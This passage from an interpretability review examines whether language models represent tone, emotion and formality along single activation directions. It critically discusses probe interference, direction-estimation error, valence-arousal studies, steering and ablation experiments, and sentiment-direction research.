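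These guarantees cover the worst case, in which every overlap pushes the reading the same way, but the overlaps usually partly cancel. If k unrelated features are active at strength 1, each adds a random cosine with variance 1/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). With k = 100 and d = 4,096, that is 10/64, or 0.16. The cut-off of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so roughly one reading in 1,500 falls on the wrong side. At a width of 768, the standard deviation is 0.36 and one reading in 12 is wrong.

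A tone probe's error can be larger than this on real texts. Interference depends on the squares of the features' strengths, so one unrelated feature ten times as strong as the rest disturbs the reading as much as 100 ordinary ones. If the model represents a letter's subject much more strongly than its tone, the subject alone could cause most of the error.

Related features cause a different problem, because their overlaps don't average out. A text whose representation consisted only of one unit along Scherbakov and colleagues' empathy direction would score 0.94 for warmth. A probe could ignore empathy by using only the part of the warmth direction that is perpendicular to the empathy direction. Garg and colleagues point out that linear reading requires only that each probe be perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector, so the two representation vectors may themselves overlap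 heavily. But the perpendicular part of the warmth direction is only a third as long as the full direction, so restoring the reading to its full scale also triples any background noise.

Linear probes detect some tone-like properties about as well as more flexible probes do. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of a concept above a random non-example. For the easier register concepts, the linear probes scored within 0.02 of the networks in all three models. Sorting texts into two classes by register therefore doesn't seem to require a curved boundary. This result gives little information about how the texts vary within each class.

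### How many examples a direction needs

Even if a model has one perfectly distinct direction for formality, a researcher has to estimate it from a limited number of texts. Suppose the difference between the two activations in a contrast pair has a squared length of 1. A fraction s of that lies along the true direction, which all the pairs share. The remaining 1 − s is specific to that pair and lies in a direction unrelated to the other pairs' remainders.

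Averaging n independent pairs leaves the shared part alone, with squared length s. The peculiar parts mostly cancel, and the squared length of their average is about (1 − s)/n. Dividing the length of the shared part by the length of the whole gives the expected cosine between the estimate and the true direction:

√( s / (s + (1 − s)/n) )

| Shared fraction s | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
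|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The formula doesn't include the model's width. A bigger model makes estimation easier only if its contrast pairs have more in common. The pairs also have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one restaurant complaint help much less than ten different complaints.

The formula fits real data quite well. Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from separate batches of stories and compared them. Both directions contain errors, so their expected agreement is the square of the cosine in the formula. With eight stories on each side of the contrast, the agreement was between 0.39 and 0.47 in the three models they compared, which corresponds to s between about 0.07 and 0.10. With these values, the formula gives 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches the range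 they measured. For 500 stories it gives about 0.98, but they measured 0.994 or more. The two batches of 500 came from one set with a fixed mix of languages and genres, which may have made them more alike than two fresh samples would be.

Eight stories were enough for fairly good classification, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. A probe can therefore work well on new texts while its direction is still very imprecise, and this imprecision can make one dimension look like several. For example, if the model used the same warmth direction in letters and product reviews, we'd still expect a cosine of about 0.4 between a direction computed from eight pairs of letters and one computed from eight pairs of reviews. A cosine of 0.4 therefore wouldn't show that warmth has a different direction in each genre.

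The remedy is to repeat the estimate within each genre. Suppose the directions estimated from two batches of letters have a cosine of 0.8, as do those from two batches of reviews, while the letter and review directions have a cosine of 0.6. The best estimate of the true cosine between genres is then 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Du and colleagues' comparison of sentiment directions across tones needs the same check. Scherbakov and colleagues did a similar check on neighbouring concepts. For each of the 1,036 concepts, the gap to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error in its direction, so warmth and empathy have different directions in these models despite their cosine of 0.94.

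The shared fraction varies a lot between datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 250 individual differences with their average in each of 36 datasets. With that many examples, the typical cosine between a difference and the average is close to √s. The differences lined up well with the average in the six datasets where steering worked best, but they were scattered in the six where it worked worst, and some were perpendicular to the average. Therefore, no single number of pairs is enough for every concept.

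### A distribution in place of a direction

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) stopped using a single vector for each concept because estimated directions are unstable. They studied 16 concepts, including birds, towns and motor races, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions of each. For each concept, they drew 1,000 random subsets of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions and trained a linear probe on every subset. The cosine similarity between the resulting directions was roughly 0.8 to 0.9. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 1,000 directions and drew new vectors from near its centre. These vectors classified descriptions about as well as the original probes, and sometimes better.

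They also tried to make Llama-2-7B write joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones. GPT-4o rated the reviews' joyfulness at up to 2.98 with vectors from near the centre of the Gaussian distribution, 3.02 with a single probe trained on all the data, and 1.80 with a difference of means. At their highest scores, the Gaussian vectors produced less garbled text than the single probe.

Zhao and colleagues describe the distribution as the concept's subspace and suggest that concepts have many facets. However, probes trained on different samples would disagree in this way even if the concept had exactly one direction, so the spread could be error in estimating that direction. The researchers also gave each coordinate its own variance and ignored correlations between coordinates, so their Gaussian spreads into practically every dimension and can't pick out a small subspace. Repeating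 the procedure with larger subsets from a larger pool of texts would test this directly, because spread from estimation error would shrink towards zero but spread from real facets would remain.

### Directions that are perpendicular by default

Most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a right angle between two concepts may mean nothing. A dispute over hierarchical concepts shows how easy it is to be misled by one.

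In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend their group's earlier work on two-valued concepts to concepts that contain other concepts. Pushing a model towards animal words shouldn't change the odds of a mammal word relative to a bird word. They prove that, if suitable vectors exist, the vector for "animal" must then be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They tested this on 593 groups of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used Gemma-2B's output-word vectors after whitening, a transformation that gives the vectors the same variance in every direction. The cosines were close to zero, as predicted, and the vectors for members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish within "animal", formed the corners of a regular-looking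 shape.

Critics reran the method on emotion words and on groups of random words. The random groups gave the same right angles and neat corners. Joy and sadness also looked perpendicular, though the critics expected them to point in opposite directions. They got similar pictures after replacing the trained word vectors with random numbers.

A simple case shows why. Whitening makes word vectors closer to perpendicular. Suppose it made them all exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Let any four words be the parent concept and any two of those be the child, and represent each concept by the average of its word vectors. The parent's dot product with itself is 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4. Its dot product with the child is 2 × (1/4) × (1/2), which is also 1/4. So the parent is exactly perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, even if the words are as unrelated as "sarcastic", "spoon",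 "Tuesday" and "evaporate". Gemma-2B has 256,000 words in 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular, but the result still holds approximately.

Park and colleagues accepted that their first experiments lacked proper baselines and added several. When they replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen one, the cosines were far from zero, so width alone couldn't explain the right angles. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained, as in the example above. They then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words, so the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's words. The cosines stayed near zero with the real vectors but shifted to around −0.2 with shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the noun hierarchy has the predicted structure, though only in the model's final layer, where whitening applies.

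On the emotion words, the researchers replied that the critics' plot didn't include an estimate of the direction for joy. With that estimate included, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. They added that some contexts make both joyful and sad words more likely, so there is no reason to expect joy and sadness to be opposites under this inner product.

The disagreement about joy and sadness is partly about where to put the origin. The two vectors are 77 degrees apart when measured from the average of the whole vocabulary, presumably because both kinds of word relate to emotion. Any two points are exactly opposite when measured from their own midpoint, so joy and sadness are too. A claim that two tones are opposite or independent is therefore incomplete unless the researchers state what they subtracted first.

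A cosine near zero between a warmth direction and a formality direction is weak evidence that the model represents them separately, because random directions in a wide model also have cosines near zero. A cosine of 0.3 at a width of 4,096 is more informative, because it is 19 standard deviations from zero for random directions. But this comparison can mislead if activations vary mostly along a few directions. The standard deviation for unrelated vectors is then about 1 over the square root of the activations' effective dimension, or 0.1 for an effective dimension of 100. It is safer to shuffle the tone labels on the actual texts and recompute the directions many times to see what cosines arise by chance.

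### Whether larger models have sharper directions

According to the formulas, a much larger model separates directions only modestly better. The largest GPT-3 model has about 25 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but it is only three times as wide. The extra width shrinks the typical cosine between random directions, and the typical interference, by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If the larger model also has three times as many features active in each text, its advantage in interference disappears.

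Some measurements compare models of different sizes, mostly small ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As size increased, a measure of how well concepts line up with the directions the model uses to produce its output rose from 0.055 to 0.118, and the number of concepts that responded to steering rose from five to nine out of 23. Both levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that disturbing the direction of an activation damaged predictions 23 times as much as an equally large change in its length in Pythia-410M, and 57 times as much in Pythia-1.4B. This suggests that the larger model relies more on direction, but the comparison covers only two models and doesn't measure how sharply either one represents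 any concept.

The other comparisons either show little difference between model sizes or cover too narrow a range of sizes to tell. Zhao and colleagues found that probes agreed with each other about as much in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 as in the 13-billion-parameter version. Scherbakov and colleagues studied only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) measured how far apart concepts are at each layer of 35 models, all with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

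No known study measures how the sharpness of a tone direction changes with model size. The closest result is in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025), where prompts expressing positive and negative emotions formed separate clusters in the final layer only in models with a width above 3,000. The paper's plots show only the two largest principal axes, so a narrower model could still separate the emotions along another axis.

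A wider model could also represent tone in more dimensions. A narrow model might use a single hostility direction for shouting, sarcasm and icy politeness, while a wider one could represent each separately. Peng and colleagues saw something like this when they enlarged their dictionaries of features. The larger dictionaries kept most of the common entries and added rarer ones, but the model itself stayed the same.

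Park and colleagues' hierarchy suggests what such a split might look like. Each kind of hostility would be the sum of a common hostility vector and a part of its own, perpendicular to the common one. Suppose the common vector has length 1 and the three separate parts are perpendicular to each other. If each separate part has length 0.5, any two kinds of hostility have a cosine of 0.8, and a probe trained only on shouting will respond to icy politeness 80% as strongly as to shouting. If each separate part has length 2, the cosine is 0.2, and the same probe will miss most icy politeness. In both cases, a probe trained on equal numbers of examples of all three kinds would respond equally to each, though the kinds would also differ from one another along two further dimensions.

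So a larger model could have a sharper direction for each kind of hostility and a blurrier one for hostility in general. One could test this by running the same contrast pairs through several sizes of one model family and comparing the shared fraction s. If larger models split the concept, s should rise with model size when all the pairs show the same kind of hostility and fall when the kinds are mixed.

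## What measurements of style and emotion show without intervening

Psychologists began counting the dimensions of attitude in the 1950s, and their results are the usual reason to expect attitude in text to have two or three dimensions.

### Dimensions of human judgement

Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a method in which people rate words on scales between opposites such as warm and cold, soft and hard, or ugly and beautiful. The scales overlap; for example, people tend to rate soft things as kind. Osgood's group found that three combined scales could replace dozens of separate ones with little loss of information: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three appeared in many countries.

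Psychologists similarly describe emotions by valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how excited or calm it is. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model places emotions around a circle on these two axes, with neutral at the centre. Many psychologists now prefer a V shape with neutral at its point, because very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings both tend to have high arousal. Others add a third axis, dominance, which is how much in control a person feels.

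Finding either scheme's axes in a model would be evidence about only part of what people mean by tone, mainly the emotional part. People rate "funeral" as unpleasant, but a writer can describe a funeral warmly, drily or stiffly. Formality also has no obvious place among valence, arousal and dominance.

### Word scales in the token table

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for Osgood's structure in the token table, which holds the vectors a model looks up before its first layer runs. They compared these vectors with ratings of 301 words on 28 scales from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. A word's score on the scale was the cosine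 between its vector and this average.

The main models were the 1-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Scales that were correlated in the survey also tended to be correlated in the models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlations between pairs of scales correlated at 0.82 with those in the survey. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

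Many pairs of the 28 directions were nearly perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and these overlaps also matched the pattern in human ratings. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the vectors, which removes much of the overlap, average agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%. This suggests that the overlaps carry meaning and aren't just a side effect of packing many features into a limited space.

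The three largest principal components of the scores accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance. If the scales were unrelated, three components would account for about 11%, or about 17% allowing for chance correlations among only 301 words. So the scales have a lot in common, but roughly half of the variance lies outside these three components. Kozlowski and colleagues examined three because research on human ratings had found three.

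The components also match Osgood's only partly. The first was clearly evaluation and the third was roughly activity, but the second doesn't correspond to potency. It ran from words such as "plain" and "slow" to words such as "spicy" and "charming", and Kozlowski and colleagues call this dimension vibrancy.

The choice of scales affects such results. Suppose a survey had 28 equally variable scales, of which 20 measured goodness, seven measured activity and one measured formality, and suppose these three qualities were independent. The components would account for 71%, 25% and 4% of the variance, and a researcher might well discard formality as noise. With ten formality scales instead of one, formality would be the second-largest component, even though the model was the same.

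Kozlowski and colleagues also ran one experiment that changed the model. They moved a word's vector along one scale by 0.35 times its length, restored the original length, and asked the model to choose between antonyms from another scale. For instance, they made "winter" more beautiful and asked whether it was more kind or cruel. As with the overlapping warmth and empathy directions, the shift also moves the word along the second scale, in proportion to the cosine. With a cosine of 0.3, that is about a tenth of the word's length. This movement follows from the geometry and doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will change. They did change, roughly in proportion to the cosine. For the most closely aligned scales, the unintended change averaged about ten percentage points in the smallest model and was smaller but still clear in the larger two. Shifting a word along a kindness direction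 can therefore affect other qualities too, even if the antonym pairs are well chosen.

The token table can't show how a model represents the tone of a sentence, because a word's vector in the table is the same wherever the word appears. "Brilliant" has one entry, whether it is sincere praise or sarcasm. Researchers have to look at activations to see the difference.

### Emotions in activations

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) is the largest emotion study. It computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first principal component of these vectors explained about 27% of their variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second explained about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with arousal.

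These figures come from *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up that applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories for the experiment, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Hollowell averaged the activations for each emotion. Because every emotion appeared with the same topics, these averages shouldn't differ much in topic. Hollowell then subtracted the overall average and removed the main directions in which emotionally neutral dialogues varied.

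Across the three model sizes, with and without further training to follow instructions, the first component held 27 to 32% of the variance and the second held 13 to 14%. The first component's correlation with valence was between 0.71 and 0.78. The second's correlation with arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67, so it isn't always a good measure of arousal. Hollowell's earlier paper, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), mentions a 2025 result in which the leading components looked more like valence and dominance. Researchers agree much more about the first axis than about the second.

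Two axes also hold only 40 to 45% of the variance among the emotion vectors in Gemma 2. The two published shares alone imply that these vectors have an effective dimension between 6 and 11 in the 27-billion-parameter base model. Some of the remaining directions may be noise, but with 1,200 stories per emotion, sampling error is unlikely to account for most of them.

The first component's share fell from 31.6% in the smallest base model to 26.7% in the largest, while its correlation with valence hardly changed. This is consistent with larger models spreading emotion over more directions. However, Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the largest from scratch, so size isn't the only difference. A single direction also doesn't necessarily separate examples better in larger models. Hollowell describes a study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which a direction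 for pain separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

These results are limited evidence about tone because Claude wrote each story to depict an emotion, and a story can depict a frightened character in a calm voice. All six Gemma models also processed the same stories, so part of their agreement with each other and with Claude could come from how Claude writes about emotions.

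Two other groups used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations for correct answers. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear probe to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then drew the emotions on a flat map that preserved these distances as well as possible.

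Choi and Weber chose two-dimensional maps of emotions to compare with human ratings of valence and arousal. The maps had a V shape, with neutral near the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions on separate arms. They matched the human ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Without the restriction to two dimensions, the effective dimension was about 17 in Gemma and 9 to 14 in Mistral.

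The figure of 17 is weaker evidence against a simple structure than it looks, because the measure of distance could produce it. Gemma's probes were on average more than 90% accurate, so most pairs of emotions were almost equally far apart. Twenty points at exactly equal distances always span 19 dimensions with the same variance in each, whichever emotions they represent. If every pair is easy to separate, the probe accuracies would be similar whether the model represents joy as close to love and far from grief or represents all three as unrelated. Choi and Weber attribute much of the spread to noise and variation irrelevant to the task, and don't claim a fixed number of dimensions. In 16 of Gemma's layers, one axis stood out from the rest more than chance would explain.

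They also tried Isomap, which measures distance in short steps between neighbouring points and so can straighten a curve. It clearly improved a one-dimensional layout of the emotions but made almost no difference with two or more dimensions. This would be expected if the emotions lie roughly along a bent path that runs from unpleasant through neutral, at the bend, to pleasant. Such a path has an intrinsic dimension of one but spans a plane.

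Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, instead report that emotions form a circle. In Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, they subtracted the average activation for neutral comments from the average for each of the 27 emotions. They asked each model to rate the emotion words for valence and arousal, and fitted one direction to each set of ratings, so the method fixed the number of dimensions at two in advance.

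In Llama, the first principal component alone correlated with the valence ratings at up to 0.89. No single component correlated with arousal above 0.54, but a combination of several reached 0.87. Flexible combinations can fit 27 points partly by luck, so Sun and colleagues also tested the two directions on 44,728 English words with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack.

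If the emotions form a true ring, valence and arousal could be a single irreducible feature under the definition that Engels and colleagues proposed. To measure how ring-like the emotions were, Sun and colleagues divided the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of the distances. The best layers scored 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3-8B and 2.76 in Qwen3-14B, but points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83. The evidence for a ring is therefore fairly weak in Qwen3-8B and absent in Qwen3-14B, although the valence and arousal directions may still be useful there.

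| Study | What the researchers compared | Dimensions | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and colleagues | 28 word scales | 3, with 40–55% of the variance | Earlier research on human ratings |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 emotions | 2 main axes, with about 41% | Leading components that match human ratings |
| Hollowell | 171 emotions | 2 main axes, with 40–45% | The same method as Sofroniew and colleagues |
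| Choi and Weber | 16 or 20 emotions | 2 for the map; effective dimension of 9–17 | The map follows human ratings; the distances determine the rest |
| Sun and colleagues | 27 emotions | 2 | Fixed before the analysis |

These studies found that valence is consistently the largest axis, that a weaker second axis often resembles arousal, and that a good deal of variation lies outside these two axes. None of them found that emotion has exactly two or three dimensions.

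### Style directions from a few word pairs

Studies of formality have been less elaborate. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, built directions for complexity, formality and figurativeness from only seven pairs of expressions each. One of the formality pairs was "my dad" and "father". They scored a text by averaging the cosines between its words' vectors and the direction. They then tested whether the scores could identify the more formal, complex or figurative of two texts with similar meanings, where guessing would be right about half the time.

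| Test | Word frequency | Fixed word vectors | One layer of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, words and phrases | 83.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Complexity, sentences | 51.0% | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| Formality, words and phrases | 61.0% | 76.8% | 68.7% |
| Formality, sentences | 41.4% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Figurativeness, sentences | 49.7% | 54.3% | 72.9% |

The language models were BERT, RoBERTa and their multilingual versions, which are small by current standards. For short texts, treating rarer words as more complex worked almost as well as using the complexity direction. Fixed word vectors, which ignore context, worked as well as a language model for judging the formality of sentences, which suggests that formality in this test depended largely on vocabulary. Figurativeness depended much more on context.

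Pairs of words can also differ in more than style. The seed pairs in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) include "winner" as a less formal word for "recipient", but a recipient hasn't necessarily won anything. A formality direction based on only a handful of pairs may include some of the difference between winning and receiving. The paper adjusts such directions using human ratings of more words.

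In whole texts, the larger risk is mistaking topic for tone. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) compared topic and style using two sources. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's very short news items cover many topics in one style. GPT-4o rewrote Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's texts in Queneau's styles. This gave four groups of 73 texts in French and four in English. In each language, the four groups cover every combination of fixed or varied topic and fixed or varied style.

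Icard and colleagues ran the texts through 12 embedding models and measured how far each group spread around its centre. Varying the topic almost always increased the spread. Varying the style increased the spread for every model when the topics also varied, but when every text was about the bus journey, it did so for eight models in French and only five in English. The group with varied topics was more spread out than the group with varied styles for nine models in French and 11 in English.

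Icard and colleagues measured these distances after compressing the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so these measurements need some caution. Spread also doesn't measure the number of directions, since seventy-three styles could be far apart along one line or close together while varying along many.

Reddit comments labelled "grief" are likely to mention deaths, and formal texts in an ordinary collection are more likely to concern law or business. A direction computed from such texts will partly measure their topic, and high accuracy on new texts from the same collection doesn't rule this out. Contrast pairs, or stories that combine every topic with every emotion, better protect against this problem.

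### A change of wording as a rotation

A difference of means treats a change of tone as the same shift for every text. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2026) instead propose a rotation for each of three changes, which are politeness, negation, and turning a statement into a conditional. They treat the outputs of text-embedding models as vectors of length 1, which lie on a sphere. Adding a fixed vector to one of these generally moves it off the sphere.

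Suppose n is the vector for a neutral sentence and v is the vector for its polite version. The shortest path between them on the sphere is an arc, whose starting direction and length are given by

log_n(v) = θ · (v − (n · v)n) / ‖v − (n · v)n‖

where θ is the angle between n and v. For each pair, the method turns the sphere so that n lands on a fixed reference point, and records where the arc leads from there. Averaging these arcs gives a single prototype for politeness. To make a new sentence polite, one turns the prototype back to that sentence's position and follows the arc.

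GPT-4.5 generated 1,000 pairs for each change in each of seven languages. Freenor and Alvarez learned a prototype of each change in one language, tested it in all seven, and measured the cosine between the predicted vector and the real one. Across three embedding models, the cosine averaged 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionals and 0.762 for politeness. Politeness also varied the most, probably because the English examples used devices such as hedging and conditional verbs, while the Tamil and Zulu ones relied on word forms.

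A cosine of 0.76 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the sentences were at the start. A blunt request and its polite version share most of their content, so even an unchanged vector could give a high score.

The rotation also had little or no advantage over a simpler method that averages the differences while staying on the sphere. Across languages, the rotation scored between 0.74 and 0.89, and the simpler method between 0.72 and 0.91. This may be because the rotation that carries n to the reference point changes only the components in the plane containing those two vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the politeness prototype probably lies outside that plane, so the rotation method moves almost every sentence in nearly the same direction.

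For politeness, the prototype looks more like a refinement of the single-direction view than an alternative to it. Like a difference of means, it can't show how many dimensions politeness has. If hedging and honorifics moved sentences in different directions, the prototype would fall somewhere between them.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined the variation that such an average hides. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in others, including one about the feelings each word evokes, and recorded how each word's activation shifted from the neutral prompt. In 23 models, each word's activation shifted in its own direction, and the first principal component explained only 7 to 15% of the variance in these shifts. They conclude that no single direction dominates.

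Their other measurements suggest a less extreme interpretation. A typical movement was only 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, so roughly half of its squared length lay along a shift common to all the words. The small first component seems to describe the variation around that average. Some of the common shift must come from the new prompt wording, which was the same for every word. Even so, the combination of a large shared shift and varied remainders resembles what Du and colleagues found for sentiment, and neither "one direction" nor "no common direction" describes it well.

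### Readable information may go unused

All of this evidence is correlational, except for the experiment on word scales. A researcher can read a property from a vector even if nothing in the model uses it. This is clearest with fixed word vectors. Lyu and colleagues judged the formality of sentences correctly 83% of the time with GloVe, which is only a table of word vectors and computes nothing from them. GloVe has a formality direction because formal words appear near different words than casual ones do.

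Hollowell built emotion vectors from Gemma 2's token tables, without running any layers, and their main axis still correlated at about 0.5 with human ratings of valence. Later activations inherit some of this information from the words. A probe that finds valence halfway through the model may therefore be detecting information the model has computed from the text, or only information that was already in its vocabulary.

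Choi and Weber found some evidence that position in this space is related to the model's behavior. When a model gave the wrong emotion, the comment's activation tended to lie closer to the boundary between the right answer and the wrong one. Using these distances to predict whether Gemma had answered correctly, they were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for always guessing the more common outcome. But an ambiguous comment could separately cause a borderline activation and a wrong answer, even if the model never used that direction to choose its answer.

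## What happens when one direction is added or removed

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it about how many dimensions a concept has.

### Sufficient, used and unique

Steering adds a direction to the activation. If this produces an effect, the direction is sufficient for that effect. Ablation removes the direction, and if this weakens the behaviour, the model uses the direction. Neither method tests whether the direction is unique, because something else in the activation could have the same effect.

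Suppose a model represents formality along two perpendicular directions, u and w, and a later layer works out how formally to write from

F = 3p + 2q

where p and q are the text's positions along u and w. A casual text has p = q = 0, so F = 0, and a formal text has p = q = 1, so F = 5. Adding 5/3 of u to the casual text raises F to 5. Steering along u is then a complete success, although the text never moved along w.

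Ablating u from the formal text lowers F to 2, which correctly suggests that 40% of the effect comes from somewhere else. But if the model produces formal wording only when F is above 2.5, a researcher who just counts formal answers will see them disappear and may conclude that u was the only direction. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that u has no effect. If the later layer used whichever of p and q was larger, removing u would change nothing, because w would supply the value instead.

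To test whether the direction u is unique, a researcher has to remove it, look for another direction in what is left, and check whether that one also changes the output.

Successful steering is also weaker evidence than it seems because many directions can have a small effect. For a small added vector v, the change in a property of the output is roughly g · v, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the property rises fastest. Any v that has a positive dot product with g will therefore raise the property a little, and half of all random directions do. At a width of 4,096, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with g, so a vector in that direction would have to be about 60 times as long as one along g to have the same effect. Adding a vector that long would normally ruin the text before it had that effect. A steering experiment therefore needs a comparison with random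 vectors of the same length.

### A single direction for sentiment

The best-known case for one direction is *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), an older study of small models. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues examined GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short film reviews from a template, changing only an adjective and a verb, and recorded the activations at the adjectives.

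They then looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. Three were a difference of means, a linear probe and the first principal axis. The fourth, K-means, sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels and takes the line between the clusters' centres as the direction. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for the direction along which altering the activation changes the model's answer most.

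In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five sentiment directions found by different methods had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, and none above 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues suggest that all five are noisy approximations of the same direction. However, every method used the same two groups of adjectives, and two well-separated groups tend to give one direction however many dimensions sentiment has. The differences between the directions also matter for ablation, because DAS and the difference of means gave directions with a cosine of 0.87, and removing one would leave about half the length of the other.

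Causal tests are more informative. In directional patching, researchers run the model on "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", then replace one text's position along the direction with the other's. If the model's output flips between positive and negative, changing that position was enough to change it. Tigges and colleagues also used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find planes and three-dimensional subspaces in Pythia-1.4B. In each case, they trained on template reviews and tested on new template reviews and real phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews with sentiment labels.

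| What they replaced | Template verdicts flipped | Treebank verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One DAS direction | 100% | 53.5% |
| Two DAS dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| Three DAS dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Extra dimensions made the results worse, but this is weak evidence that one dimension is enough. One direction already flipped every template verdict, so a second dimension could not improve on that, and DAS may have fitted it to incidental features of the template. Nearly half of the treebank verdicts didn't flip. Testing whether real reviews need a second dimension would require training the larger subspaces on real reviews.

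Tigges and colleagues also identified nine attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that GPT-2 Small used to judge the template reviews. Patching these heads at the adjective and verb flipped 58% of verdicts when done along only the sentiment direction and 97% when done along all directions, so the sentiment direction accounted for most, but not all, of their effect.

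The direction also reflects a word's context as well as the word itself, which a fixed table of word vectors can't do. Tigges and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 27 examples with negated words, such as "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, the negated word's position along the direction changed from positive to negative or the reverse in 78 to 100% of cases, depending on how they had found the direction.

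### What the missing 24% means

Tigges and colleagues tested ablation on treebank reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

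Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of above-chance accuracy. This loss is included in the 76%. The model seems to store the sentiment of a phrase at the comma that follows and use it from there later. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more than removing the sentiment direction. So almost all the information that the model needed for this task and could get only from the commas lay along that direction.

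The 24% that survived shows that the model could still classify some reviews without the direction, but not that a second sentiment direction exists. The DAS direction came from template reviews, so it may have missed part of the direction the model uses for real reviews. Words such as "masterpiece" might make the answer "positive" more likely without the model representing sentiment in general. Tigges and colleagues also mention self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for damage to earlier ones.

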